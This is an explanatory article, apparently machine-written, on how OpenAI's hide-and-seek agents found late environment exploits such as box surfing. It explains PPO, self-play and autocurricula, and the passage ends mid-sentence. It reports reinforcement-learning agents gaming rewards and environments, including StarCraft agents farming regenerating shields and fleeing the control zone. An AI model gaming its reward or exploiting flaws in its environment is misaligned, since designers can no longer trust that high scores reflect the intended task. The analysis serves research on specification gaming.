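# Late-emerging environment exploits in long multi-agent reinforcement-learning runs

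## How were OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents trained?

In September 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played nearly 500 million games of hide-and-seek. The agents' strategies developed in six stages, starting with running and chasing and moving on to forts, ramps and locks. In the fifth stage, seekers rode on top of boxes to get over walls. This relied on a feature of the simulated physics that the designers had not planned for, and it appeared after about 380 million games, long after they thought the agents had stopped finding new strategies.

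The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for how well it does, and is adjusted so that behavior that led to more reward becomes more likely. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether competition could drive agents to acquire skills that no one had written a reward for. They point out that an agent training alone on a fixed task has little room to improve once it has solved the task.

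### The game

The game runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of solid objects, and each agent is a simulated sphere. Each game, called an episode, lasts 240 timesteps. For each episode, the software generates a new arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes (at least three of them elongated), two movable ramps, and a random layout of fixed walls and rooms.

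At each timestep, an agent can move, grab an object and lock an object, all at once. It moves by applying a force to itself along two axes and a torque that turns it. When it grabs, the nearest object stays attached to it until it lets go. When it locks an object in place, only its own team can unlock it. Grabbing and locking work only on objects in front of the agent and within a small radius.

Each agent receives numerical data rather than images. The data include the positions and velocities of objects and agents inside a 135-degree cone in front of it, if nothing blocks its view, plus the sizes of the boxes. The agent also receives readings from 30 range sensors spaced around its body and the remaining preparation time.

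The hiders get a head start, called preparation time. For the first 96 timesteps, 40% of the episode, the seekers cannot move and every agent's reward is zero. At each of the remaining 144 timesteps, each hider gets +1 and each seeker −1 if no seeker can see any hider. If a seeker can see even one hider, each hider gets −1 and each seeker +1. An agent's total from these rewards can therefore range from −144 to +144. The only other reward is a −10 penalty for an agent that strays too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square.

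Boxes, ramps and locks affect that reward only by changing who sees whom. An agent earns nothing for touching an object, and a hider behind an existing wall scores the same as one inside a fort it built. Baker and colleagues note that earlier researchers who got agents to use tools had usually rewarded the tool use itself.

The code OpenAI released builds the game in layers. It starts with a bare simulated world, uses modules to add boxes, ramps and walls, then uses "wrappers" to add the rewards and the mechanics of grabbing and locking. The designers wrote the individual rules by hand, but the physics engine determines what happens when an agent combines a grab, a ramp, a box and a push, and nobody had worked through all the combinations. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies the agents found.

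### Self-play

A policy is the trained network that turns an agent's observations into probabilities over its actions. OpenAI trained a single policy for all the agents. The observations include the agent's team, so the same weights can control both hiders and seekers. Each agent acts on its own observations and its own memory of the episode. When Baker and colleagues gave every agent separate parameters instead, all six stages still appeared, but the agents needed more games to reach them.

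The agents began by moving randomly, according to TechTalks' *What happens when AI plays hide-and-seek 500 million times* (2019), as a network with random starting weights does. They had no human games to imitate. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* compares the agents at this stage to confused toddlers, scurrying forward and backward.

This kind of training, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, is called self-play. The idea is old. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program reached the level of the best human players after more than a million games against itself, and the Go program AlphaGo later used the same approach. Self-play gives an agent opponents of the right difficulty. A beginner learns little from losing every game to a grandmaster, and soon stops improving if they play only other beginners. Because the hiders and seekers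 run on the same weights, each side always faces an opponent that has trained for exactly as long as it has.

Self-play also changes what there is to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who finds it has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The rules barely change, but every good move by one player now creates a problem for the other to solve.

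Leibo and colleagues coined the word "autocurriculum" for the resulting sequence of problems. In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges to help an agent learn, usually from easy to hard. In an autocurriculum, the learners generate the series themselves. For example, once the hiders start shutting themselves in, seekers that have become good at chasing get less reward for it, and training begins to change their behavior again. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", where exploitation means doing what currently seems best, not exploiting a bug. The agent ends up in unfamiliar situations without looking for them, because its opponent has changed the world around it.

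An autocurriculum doesn't guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the same three moves forever, and Leibo and colleagues warn that the same can happen in richer games if agents forget how to beat strategies they met long ago. They write that successful self-play systems generally guard against this by including a wide range of older opponents in training. Telling whether a particular autocurriculum is progressing or cycling requires looking at what the agents do.

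### From recorded games to a better policy

To learn from a game, the training procedure has to identify which actions helped. This is hard in hide-and-seek because hiders build during the preparation phase, when no agent receives a reward, and benefit dozens or hundreds of timesteps later.

The procedure deals with the delay through a second network, the value function, which predicts how much reward an agent can still expect from a given situation. Comparing those predictions with what then happened gives each action an advantage, an estimate of how much better it turned out than the policy's average action in that situation. Baker and colleagues computed it as

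$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{l}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at timestep $t$ and $V(s_t)$ is the predicted value of the situation at that moment. The quantity $\delta_t$ is a one-step surprise: the reward that just came in, plus the new prediction, minus the old one. The advantage adds up the surprises that follow an action and gives later ones less weight. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.998, so that a reward on the last timestep still counts for about 62% of its face value on the first. The second factor, $\lambda$, was 0.95.

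With these numbers, the weight on a surprise halves roughly every 13 timesteps. A surprise 96 timesteps after an action, the full length of the preparation phase, contributes only about 0.6% of its size to the credit for that action. Fort building would be nearly unlearnable from this direct credit alone, so most of the credit has to come through changes in predicted value. Once the value function predicts more reward when a fort is closed, the predicted value jumps as the last box slides into place, and the hider that pushed it gets credit immediately.

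Good predictions therefore matter a lot, so Baker and colleagues gave the value function the complete state of the game, including everything behind a wall or outside the agent's 135-degree field of view. The agents get no extra information during play, because the value function is used only in training and the policy acts only on what its own agent can observe. When the value function was limited to the agent's own view, agents trained with the same amount of compute never got past the third stage, in which seekers use ramps.

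The step that changes the policy is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, a method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed at OpenAI two years before. It searches for network weights $\theta$ that make the following quantity large:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(l_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(l_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\hat{A}_t\right)\right],\qquad l_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

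The ratio $l_t$ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy, which produced the recorded games. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the recorded play. Without clipping, the objective would favor making good actions as likely as possible and bad ones as unlikely as possible. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the objective stops improving once the ratio has risen 20% for a good action or fallen 20% for a bad one. If the old policy made a certain grab 10% of the time and it turned out well, the objective improves until the grab's probability reaches 12%, then stays flat. If the grab turned out badly, the improvement stops at 8%. The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided. If an update accidentally makes a good action less likely, the objective still falls by the full amount, so training still pushes the probability back up.

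The method limits updates because large ones can ruin a policy. Schulman and colleagues tested versions of it on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on the updates, the average was −0.39, mainly because one task ended up far worse than random. The clipped formula still appears in the same form in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), as background to work on language models.

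PPO limits how much the policy changes in a single round. After each round the new policy becomes the old one, and the 20% limit applies from there. An action that starts at a probability of 1% and grows by a fifth every round reaches about 95% after 25 rounds. Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for shifting its action probabilities, but this shift was also measured from the most recent policy, and clipping did better. No term in the hide-and-seek objective keeps the agents close to their starting policy, so over hundreds of millions of games they could move as far from it as the reward favored.

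Baker and colleagues used the following main settings.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 1.6 million parameters | How much the model can store |
| Batch size | 64,000 chunks of 10 timesteps | How much recorded play goes into one update |
| Clipping parameter $\epsilon$ | 0.2 | How far one round of training has reason to move an action's probability |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | How strongly training favors keeping actions random |
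| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.998 | How much later reward counts |
| $\lambda$ | 0.95 | How quickly credit fades with delay |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | How far each update moves the weights |

The network is tiny by current standards, but each batch holds 640,000 timesteps, as many as one agent experiences in about 2,700 complete games. Runs with batches of 16,000 chunks or fewer never reached the fourth stage within the episodes OpenAI allotted them. The system uses each chunk for at most four rounds of optimization, then trains on data from newer games.

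The entropy coefficient sets the weight of the entropy bonus, the only part of the training objective that directly encourages agents to try something different. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no action such as grabbing, it is highest (about 0.69) when the policy grabs half the time, and falls to about 0.06 when the policy grabs 99% of the time. Schulman and colleagues suggest adding a small multiple of entropy to the objective "to ensure sufficient exploration". Without this bonus, a policy's probabilities can concentrate on a passable behavior until the agent never samples the alternatives, and training cannot reinforce actions the agent never takes.

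The entropy bonus is weak, with a coefficient of 0.01. Making a grab decision evenly split rather than nearly certain adds less than 0.01 to the objective, while the training procedure rescales advantages to a typical size of about 1. In practice, the bonus determines an agent's choice only where the choice makes little difference to reward. It also acts one timestep at a time, adding some randomness to the agent's actions without steering it toward unfamiliar places or arrangements of objects. Baker and colleagues write that the agents had no direct incentive to explore. Strictly speaking, the entropy bonus is such an incentive, but it is a weak one and unlikely to explain how the agents learned to build forts and use ramps.

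The agents trained on the same infrastructure as OpenAI Five, the company's program for the video game Dota 2. Thor Benson (2019), who interviewed lead researcher Bowen Baker for the online magazine Inverse, reports that the agents finished nearly 500 million games within five days, playing about 4,000 at a time. The paper's own figures roughly agree. Part of the training covered 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours, and at that pace 500 million would take a little over five days.

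### Environment exploits and badly written rewards

An environment exploit is a way of getting reward that the rules or physics of a simulated world allow but its designers did not intend. It is easy to confuse with the result of a badly written reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them, separates the two by where the fault lies. When the reward is at fault, the agent acts within the intended workings of the world but earns points for something nobody wanted. When the environment is at fault, the reward may describe the goal well, but the agent reaches it through a glitch or a gap in the rules. Designers fix the first problem by changing the reward and the second by fixing the bug or adding the missing rule.

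Two of their cases come from the same benchmark, in which learning agents fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. This reward was flawed because one of the game's races regenerates its shields, and agents fighting those units learned to delay the killing blow, let the shields recover and damage them again. In early experiments without such intermediate rewards, the agents instead learned to run out of the zone in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over the team and fought the battle quite competently. The reward was not at fault in this case, since the designers did want their agents to win battles. The problem was what the software did at the edge of the zone.

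Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between reward flaws and environment flaws fuzzy, and the −10 penalty in hide-and-seek supports their view. In early builds, the play area had no edge. Hiders used their head start to grab a wall and then backed away behind it indefinitely, so the seekers never saw them. The flaw could be in the reward, which gave hiders no reason to stay nearby, or in the environment, which had no boundary. OpenAI changed both, putting walls around the arena and adding the penalty for leaving it.

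Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both kinds. In its narrower sense, the term means scoring well on the reward as written without doing the task it was meant to measure. Box surfing does not fit that definition well, because a seeker on a moving box really does find the hiders, which was its whole task. It counts as an environment exploit because the designers did not expect it. Ramp climbing did not surprise them, but Baker told Quanta Magazine of box surfing, "We were not expecting that to happen". The agents had no way to detect this difference, since the simulator moves a surfed box by the same rules as a dragged one, and seekers get the same +1 for spotting a hider from the top of a box as from a ramp.

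## What did the agents learn, and which flaws in the game did they exploit?

After the initial stage of running and chasing, Baker and colleagues count a new stage each time one side learns to counter the other side's current strategy. Apart from box surfing, these strategies use boxes, ramps and locks roughly as the designers intended.

The table shows roughly how many games the agents had played when each stage began. The times in the last column assume the whole run went at the pace OpenAI reported for part of it.

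| Stage | Side with the new strategy | Total games | Games since the previous stage | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | 0 | – | – |
| Fort building | Hiders | 25 million | 25 million | 6 hours |
| Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million | 75 million | 26 hours |
| Ramp defense | Hiders | 110 million | 10 million | 28 hours |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million | 270 million | 4 days |
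| Surf defense | Hiders | 458 million | 78 million | 5 days |

Baker and colleagues give the figures up to box surfing, but none for surf defense. The 458 million figure for surf defense comes from Quanta Magazine.

### From chasing to ramp defense

In the first stage, hiders learn to earn more reward by moving away from seekers, and seekers learn to chase them. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019) describes the hiders' flight as crude and the seekers' pursuit as gradually more structured. Hiders also duck behind walls and loose objects, but this is a weak way to hide because the team counts as hidden only if every member is.

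After about 25 million games, the hiders begin using their head start to build forts. They drag boxes together or against a wall, lock them in place and stay inside. Skill at chasing now helps the seekers very little, because they can't see through the boxes or unlock them to pull the fort apart. In one game that Baker and colleagues trace step by step, the hiders finish a fort of three boxes before the seekers can move, and the seekers never get past it. Hiders who manage this collect the full +144. They also learn to share the work, often by each bringing a separate box.

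The forts have no roof, however, and about 75 million games later the seekers learn to drag a ramp up to a fort, climb it and jump in. In the traced game, the hiders have closed themselves in with two boxes and an existing wall, and a seeker needs only one ramp to reach them.

The hiders learn to counter the ramps within about 10 million games. During the preparation phase, they drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there, then build their fort a safe distance away, so the seekers can no longer bring a ramp to it. Securing the ramps takes preparation time that the hiders also need for building. According to the World Economic Forum, two hiders often don't have time to go after the ramps together, so one prepares the fort while the other deals with the ramps.

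OpenAI also trained agents in a simpler arena, the quadrant environment, where the hiders defended against ramps differently. This arena has two boxes, one ramp, and a fixed room in one corner with one or two doors. Agents can lock the boxes but not the ramp. The hiders learned to pull the ramp into the room with them and then block the doors with the boxes. In one traced game, a hider fetches the ramp while its teammate drags a box out of a corner and passes it over.

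Taking the ramp inside is a more complete defense than locking it outside, because the seekers can't reach it. In the main game, the hiders leave the locked ramps in the open, where seekers can't move them but can still climb them.

### The stage that OpenAI thought was the last

Baker and colleagues believed that ramp defense would be the final stage, because the hiders had locked down both ramps, "seemingly removing the only tool the seekers have at their disposal." According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four stages had surprised the researchers, and after the fourth they suspected that the agents had nothing left to learn. At the pace in the table, the next stage emerged after almost three more days of training.

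"We were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge," Baker told Benson. In another surprise, hiders guarding food in one variant of the game learned to push the frozen seekers into a corner and wall them in.

The designers' expectation was reasonable, because climbing a locked ramp at the edge of the arena doesn't by itself get a seeker any closer to a fort in the middle. They did not realize that a box could carry the seeker from the ramp to the fort.

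### How box surfing works

In the game that Baker and colleagues use to illustrate it, a single hider has locked both ramps and shut itself in a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. It has left other boxes unlocked. A seeker then does the following:

1. It grabs an unlocked square box and drags it to the edge of the play area, next to one of the locked ramps.
2. It climbs the ramp and moves across onto the top of the box. The ramp is essential here, because the boxes are too high for an agent to climb directly.
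3. It grabs the box underneath it and keeps hold.
4. It applies its ordinary movement force, and the box slides across the floor with the seeker on top.
5. When the box reaches the edge of the fort, the seeker jumps inside.

The fourth step is possible because the simulated agents move without pushing against anything. When an agent chooses to move, the simulator applies a force directly to its body, whether or not it is touching the ground. A real person standing on a crate and holding on to it couldn't drive it steadily across the floor, because every push forward on their body would come from an equal push backward on the crate.

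For an agent of mass $m_a$ attached to a box of mass $m_b$, a simple version of the motion is

$$(m_a+m_b)\,a = F - f$$

where $a$ is the acceleration of the pair, $F$ is the agent's movement force and $f$ is friction between the box and the floor. For the person on the crate, $F$ would drop out of the equation, because the push on the person and the push on the crate cancel. In the simulator, there is no opposite push, so the box moves whenever $F$ is larger than $f$. In effect, the agent has a small jet engine strapped to its body, and it can take along anything it is holding.

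Surfing raises the seekers' reward even when the seeker takes a long time to arrive. If a secure fort kept the hiders out of sight for all 144 timesteps that count, each seeker would finish with −144. If a seeker instead surfed into the fort with 60 timesteps left and kept a hider in view until the end, each seeker would lose a point on each of the first 84 timesteps and gain one on each of the last 60, finishing with −24. A surfing seeker may also spot a hider before reaching the fort, because it is high enough to see over walls.

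### Is box surfing a physics bug?

Several accounts describe the agents as exploiting flaws in the game's physics. Dharna and colleagues write that the seekers exploited "a bug in the physics simulator." *Ready or Not*, a short news item about the experiment, describes the agents as "hacking the game world's physics." OpenAI encouraged this reading in a tweet, reproduced by the news site The Sociable, which said the agents had learned to "break our simulated physics."

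In a more detailed explanation that Dharna and colleagues quote, OpenAI attributes the behavior to the agents' "actuation mechanism," the rule that turns an agent's chosen action into a force in the simulation. OpenAI chose to let that force act whether or not the agent was on the ground. It also set the rule for grabbing, which was supposed to limit agents to objects in front of them but evidently let them grab a box underneath them too. MuJoCo then moved the agent and the attached box together, and none of these accounts identifies an error in its calculations.

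Surfing seems to have exploited the rules for the agents' actions rather than a flaw in the physics engine. OpenAI could have prevented it by changing only those rules, either by switching off the movement force whenever an agent was not touching the floor or by stopping agents from grabbing an object they were standing on. Moving the game to a different physics engine with the same rules would probably not have prevented surfing.

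The force that moves an agent has no equal and opposite force, which violates Newton's third law, so in that sense the simulated physics is wrong. But the agents had relied on this force since their first game, every time they ran or dragged a box. On the ground, the missing reaction makes no visible difference, because the floor wouldn't have moved anyway. It matters only when an agent stands on something that can slide.

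Box surfing is therefore better described as an unforeseen consequence of how OpenAI defined moving and grabbing. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction. They list surfing among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents exploited, and list inaccuracies in the physics simulation as a separate item.

They also call these behaviors unwanted and say that finding ways to build environments without them is an important research direction. Yet box surfing is one of the six strategies the paper presents as its main result.

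### Surf defense

The hiders counter surfing by locking both ramps and every box they aren't using before they build. In the game that Baker and colleagues trace, the hiders finish the locking in the preparation phase and still have time to build a fort out of three boxes. The seekers find nothing they can move and never get into the fort.

This was the last new strategy of the run, so training ended with the hiders defending against the exploit. The defense was far from complete. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered this defense, which means the seekers' reward was still rising, because the two teams' rewards are opposites.

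The likely reason, they write, is that teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock all the boxes. An arena can contain nine boxes and two ramps. A lone hider would have to deal with all 11 in 96 timesteps, which leaves fewer than nine for each, including travel time. It also has to drag some boxes into position for the fort. Missing one box can be enough, since a seeker needs only one loose box and a ramp it can climb.

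Larger teams of hiders lock more boxes during preparation, but not in proportion to their size. Teams of two lock 25% more than a lone hider, and teams of three lock 36% more.

The hiders' falling reward also shows why reward is a poor guide to what the agents have learned. It fell steadily while the hiders were learning something new and useful. Baker and colleagues make the general point that reward in a competitive game can't reliably show whether both sides are improving together or have stopped improving.

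The researchers write that the environment allows a limited range of strategies and that agents would probably not progress beyond these six stages. Their earlier prediction about the fourth stage had been wrong, and they tested this one much less. The agents played only about 40 million games between surf defense and the end of the run, compared with 270 million between ramp defense and box surfing.

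### How firm are the dates?

To follow the stages, Baker and colleagues measured the largest distance that any box or ramp moved, both in the preparation phase and over the game, and counted how many objects of each type were locked at the end of each. When hiders learn to build forts, they move and lock far more boxes during preparation. When seekers learn to use ramps, the ramps move more in the main part of the game. The number of boxes locked during preparation also rises when hiders learn surf defense.

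Box surfing shows up least clearly in the statistics, as only a slight increase in how far boxes move after the preparation phase. Seekers can also move a box by dragging it, and the statistic doesn't record whether anyone was standing on top. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that measurements like these can be ambiguous because, for instance, they don't show which direction an object moved. Recognizing surfing as a new strategy required watching games.

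The paper doesn't give a threshold for when a stage begins, such as the share of games in which a seeker surfs, so the 380 million figure isn't strictly an onset, meaning the point at which an exploit becomes common by a stated measure. Individual seekers could have surfed occasionally well before then.

The results come from three independent training runs. Baker and colleagues plot each run alongside the average, but in the text they give one rounded number per stage, so these numbers are approximate. The intervals in the text add up to about 110 million games for ramp defense. In a separate test of how batch size affects training, agents trained with the default settings took 132.3 million games to reach the same stage, about 20% more. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The test may have used a stricter criterion for the stage, or the runs may have differed. Even counting from the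 later figure, box surfing arrived almost 250 million games after ramp defense.

News reports add some confusion:

- Quanta Magazine puts box surfing at almost 390 million games, close to the paper's 380 million.
- TechTalks puts surf defense at 480 million games, against Quanta's 458 million. It also has a couple of hundred million games passing between ramp use and ramp defense, where the paper has 10 million, so Quanta's figure seems the safer one.
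- Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* puts ramp use at 75 million games and ramp defense at about 85 million. These numbers would match the paper's if the article had left out the first 25 million games. But it also describes hiders passing boxes to each other and taking the ramp inside, as they did in the quadrant environment, so its dates may belong to that simpler game.

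The number of stages also depended on the arena. Baker and colleagues saw all six in the standard game, which randomized the arenas and teams. All six also appeared with one agent on each side, and when every game used seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, however, teams of one to three agents reached only the fourth stage, and games with one agent on each side reached only the second.

Agents in the quadrant environment also did not progress beyond ramp defense. Surfing would have been difficult there because the hiders blocked the doors with both boxes and kept the only ramp inside with them.

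### Running away, removing ramps and flying over walls

OpenAI described three other exploits without giving dates for them. At least one turned up early in the project, so not every exploit appeared as late as box surfing.

In the early exploit, from the first builds of the environment, hiders grabbed a wall and ran endlessly behind it. Dharna and colleagues say this meant the hiders would always win. The technology site Packt Hub, which lists the exploits much as OpenAI described them, says hiders learned it only "in rare cases." Both accounts can be true if hiders discovered the trick in few training runs but could hardly lose once they had it.

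The tests without walls suggest that agents in the early builds of the environment didn't need to train for very long before they started running away. The early build alone doesn't show this, because agents could have played in it for a long time first. In two of the tests without walls, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields, which is a milder form of the same idea. Baker and colleagues count this as the second stage of those runs. It replaced fort building, and the agents never got past it. The move is also simple, since a hider only has to grab one object and keep going, and needs no ramp or lock.

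A second exploit let hiders get rid of the ramps. Dharna and colleagues explain that a hider could push a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, and the ramp would go through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. OpenAI attributes this to hiders abusing MuJoCo's contact physics, the part of the engine that is supposed to stop solid objects from passing through each other. This exploit is a true physics bug, because no rule about moving or grabbing objects lets a ramp go through a wall.

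The agents must have learned to push ramps through the outer walls after OpenAI added those walls, but the exact timing is unknown. Engadget writes that they "eventually" learned it and gives no number of games.

Removing the ramps would have been a better defense than locking them, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp, and box surfing depends on this. If the hiders had reliably pushed both ramps out of the arena, the seekers would have had no way to get on top of a box, so the hiders can't have done this routinely in the runs where box surfing took hold. Perhaps the angle needed to push a ramp out was too hard to hit consistently, or the hiders learned the trick in a different version of the game.

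None of these accounts says whether OpenAI fixed the flaw. In the quadrant environment, agents lost reward for taking an object outside the arena, but Baker and colleagues don't say whether they added this penalty to discourage hiders from exploiting the flaw.

In the third exploit, the seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI posted a clip of it on Twitter on September 17, 2019, as The Sociable shows. Seekers normally place a ramp against a fort, climb it and jump over, but here the ramp and the wall together throw the seeker into the air. OpenAI doesn't explain what produces the extra lift, so it's hard to say whether the fault lies in the contact physics or in the agents' ability to keep pushing themselves forward after they leave the ground. It also doesn't say when in training the seekers learned to do this, or whether it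 changed the environment to stop them.

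## Why did box surfing take hundreds of millions of games to appear?

Box surfing is the only one of OpenAI's environment exploits with a published time of emergence. It appeared after about 380 million games, which took only about four days of training because the agents played nearly 4 million games an hour.

Box surfing appeared after about 380 million games, and 270 million of those (71%) came after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps. Seekers also took longer than hiders, on average, to counter a new strategy. They needed 75 million games to find a way into forts and 270 million to get around locked ramps, while hiders needed 10 million to counter ramp use and 78 million to counter surfing.

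The delay has three plausible explanations. Seekers may have had little to gain from surfing at first (incentive). They may rarely have performed the whole sequence by chance (exploration). When they did, training may have reinforced it only weakly (signal).

### Surfing didn't pay while ramps were free

If a seeker can move a ramp, surfing is a slower way into the fort. Suppose, for illustration, that a seeker with a free ramp gets in with 100 timesteps left and keeps a hider in view until the end. It loses a point on each of the first 44 scored timesteps and gains one on each of the last 100, finishing with +56. If it surfs in with 60 timesteps left, it finishes with −24, which is 80 points worse. Once the hiders have locked both ramps, a seeker that doesn't surf stays outside the closed fort and finishes with −144, so surfing is 120 points better.

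Training compares each action with what the policy usually achieves from the same situation. Once seekers had learned to use free ramps, a seeker that surfed successfully would have done worse than usual, so training would have made surfing less likely. This applies mainly to the 10 million or so games between when seekers learned to use ramps and when hiders learned to defend against them. Before then, seekers usually didn't get into a closed fort, so training would have reinforced a successful surf. But moving a ramp up to the fort was a simpler way in, and the seekers learned that first.

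*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in a much simpler model. A forager starts at a food source worth 1 per timestep and doesn't know about a richer one elsewhere. If the richer source is worth 2.5 and lies 10 steps away, the forager does best by never exploring, because it gives up more by exploring than it gains. If the source is worth 5, or lies only 5 steps away, the forager does better with some exploration. The model is only an analogy, since it is about animals that explore at a fixed rate, but a seeker that fetches a box also gives up time it could spend searching.

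Incentive helps explain why box surfing came after ramp defense, but it doesn't easily explain the 270-million-game delay between them. Ramp defense followed ramp use within 10 million games, so agents could respond quickly to a new incentive.

The incentive to surf may have grown slowly. Ramp defense was probably unreliable at first, especially in games with a single hider, who had to deal with two ramps and build a fort in 96 timesteps. As long as hiders often left a ramp free, it was reasonable for seekers to look for one. Hiders may have needed some of the 270 million games to learn to defend ramps reliably enough to make surfing worthwhile for seekers.

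A new strategy can also change average reward only slightly, even after agents have learned it. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) gives average rewards per game for a small version of the quadrant game, with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Hiders averaged about −20 while the agents were running and chasing, and about 30 once they could barricade themselves in. When the seeker learned to use the ramp, the hiders' average fell to about 25, a drop only about a tenth as large as their gain from barricades.

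### A seeker had to stumble on the whole sequence

To surf into a fort, a seeker has to move a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, grab the box from above, steer it to the fort and jump in. It gets no reward for the early steps alone. If each of the five steps has a 25% chance of happening at the right moment, the whole sequence happens about once in 1,000 attempts. At 16% per step, it happens about once in 10,000, and at 10%, once in 100,000. Fairly small changes in the chance of each step therefore greatly affect how often the seeker gets into the fort this way.

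*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses a puzzle called deep-sea exploration to show how severe this problem can be. A boat starts in the top left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. At every step it moves down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner may hold treasure, and the boat can open it only by going right $N$ times in a row. Each move right along this route carries a small penalty, so an agent that hasn't yet found the treasure learns to go left.

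With $N$ rows, an agent that picks directions at random reaches the chest with probability $(1/2)^N$, so it needs $2^N$ episodes on average. For 50 rows, that is more than a quadrillion. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure, and remembers which actions move it right, needs at most 50 episodes. Osband and colleagues use the term "dithering" for exploring by adding randomness to individual actions, and show that the time dithering methods need also grows as $2^N$. The entropy bonus in hide-and-seek encourages much the same kind of exploration.

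The seekers had some advantages over the boat. By the time of ramp defense they could already climb ramps, so they didn't have to discover every step from scratch. They could also earn reward before finishing the sequence, because a seeker on a box can see over walls. The arenas were randomized, so a box must sometimes have ended up right next to a locked ramp, which would have saved the seeker the first step.

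Other researchers have used easier starting positions to help agents learn. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) describes a ramp-use task in OpenAI's hide-and-seek world where training begins with the ramp already against the wall and the seeker beside it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar approach, in which OpenAI randomized the health of Roshan, a powerful monster, so that in some games the agents could kill him easily and learn that it was worth doing.

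Exploration alone could explain the whole delay between ramp defense and surfing only if a seeker's odds of surfing into a fort by luck were worse than about one in 100 million per episode. If the three team sizes were equally common, each game had two seekers on average, and seekers played about 540 million individual episodes in that period. At one success in 10,000 episodes, they would have surfed into a fort about 54,000 times. Even at one in a million, they would have done it about 540 times.

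That seems unlikely for seekers that already knew how to climb ramps, but it is possible. After ramp defense emerged, seekers that went to a ramp usually found it locked, so training may have taught them to avoid ramps. This would have made surfing even rarer just when it had become useful.

### A rare success had to change the policy

An agent can find a reward once without learning to get it again. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) measured finding and learning separately in runs of 12,000 episodes on a version of the deep-sea puzzle. With 12 rows, a method called A2C found the reward in all 15 runs and was succeeding in 89% of episodes by the end. With 14 rows, it still found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its final success rate was zero. In a related test, PPO, the method OpenAI used for hide-and-seek, solved the puzzle in most runs only when it had 8 rows or fewer.

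In hide-and-seek, the training procedure averages each surfing success with a large amount of other play before it updates the network. Batch size determines how much. The default batch of 64,000 chunks holds the equivalent of about 2,667 agent-episodes, where an agent-episode is one agent's experience of one complete game. A batch of 8,000 chunks holds about 333. If the full surfing sequence occurs with probability $p$ per agent-episode, the chance that a batch of $n$ agent-episodes contains it at least once is

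$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The frequencies in the table are illustrative, not measurements.

| How often the sequence occurs | Batch size | Expected successes per batch | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 agent-episodes | 64,000 | 2.7 | 93% |
| Once in 1,000 agent-episodes | 8,000 | 0.33 | 28% |
| Once in 10,000 agent-episodes | 64,000 | 0.27 | 23% |
| Once in 10,000 agent-episodes | 8,000 | 0.03 | 3% |

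The real system used chunks of only 10 timesteps, so it split a 60-timestep surfing attempt into six or seven pieces, which could end up in different batches. Baker and colleagues also kept a buffer of 320,000 chunks, five times the default batch, and could use each chunk up to four times, so a single success could influence several updates.

The table also overstates the disadvantage of small batches. Eight small batches contain as much play as one large batch, so the chance that at least one of the eight contains a success is also 93%. A success also has more weight in a small batch, where it is one episode in 333 instead of one in 2,667. But most small batches contain no surfing, and the network still changes after each of them, which can weaken what it learned from the last success.

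McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this should matter. Every update relies on an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which changing the network's weights would improve it fastest. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, so in a batch one-eighth the size, the typical error is about 2.8 times larger. They compare the error with the gradient itself in a quantity called the noise scale:

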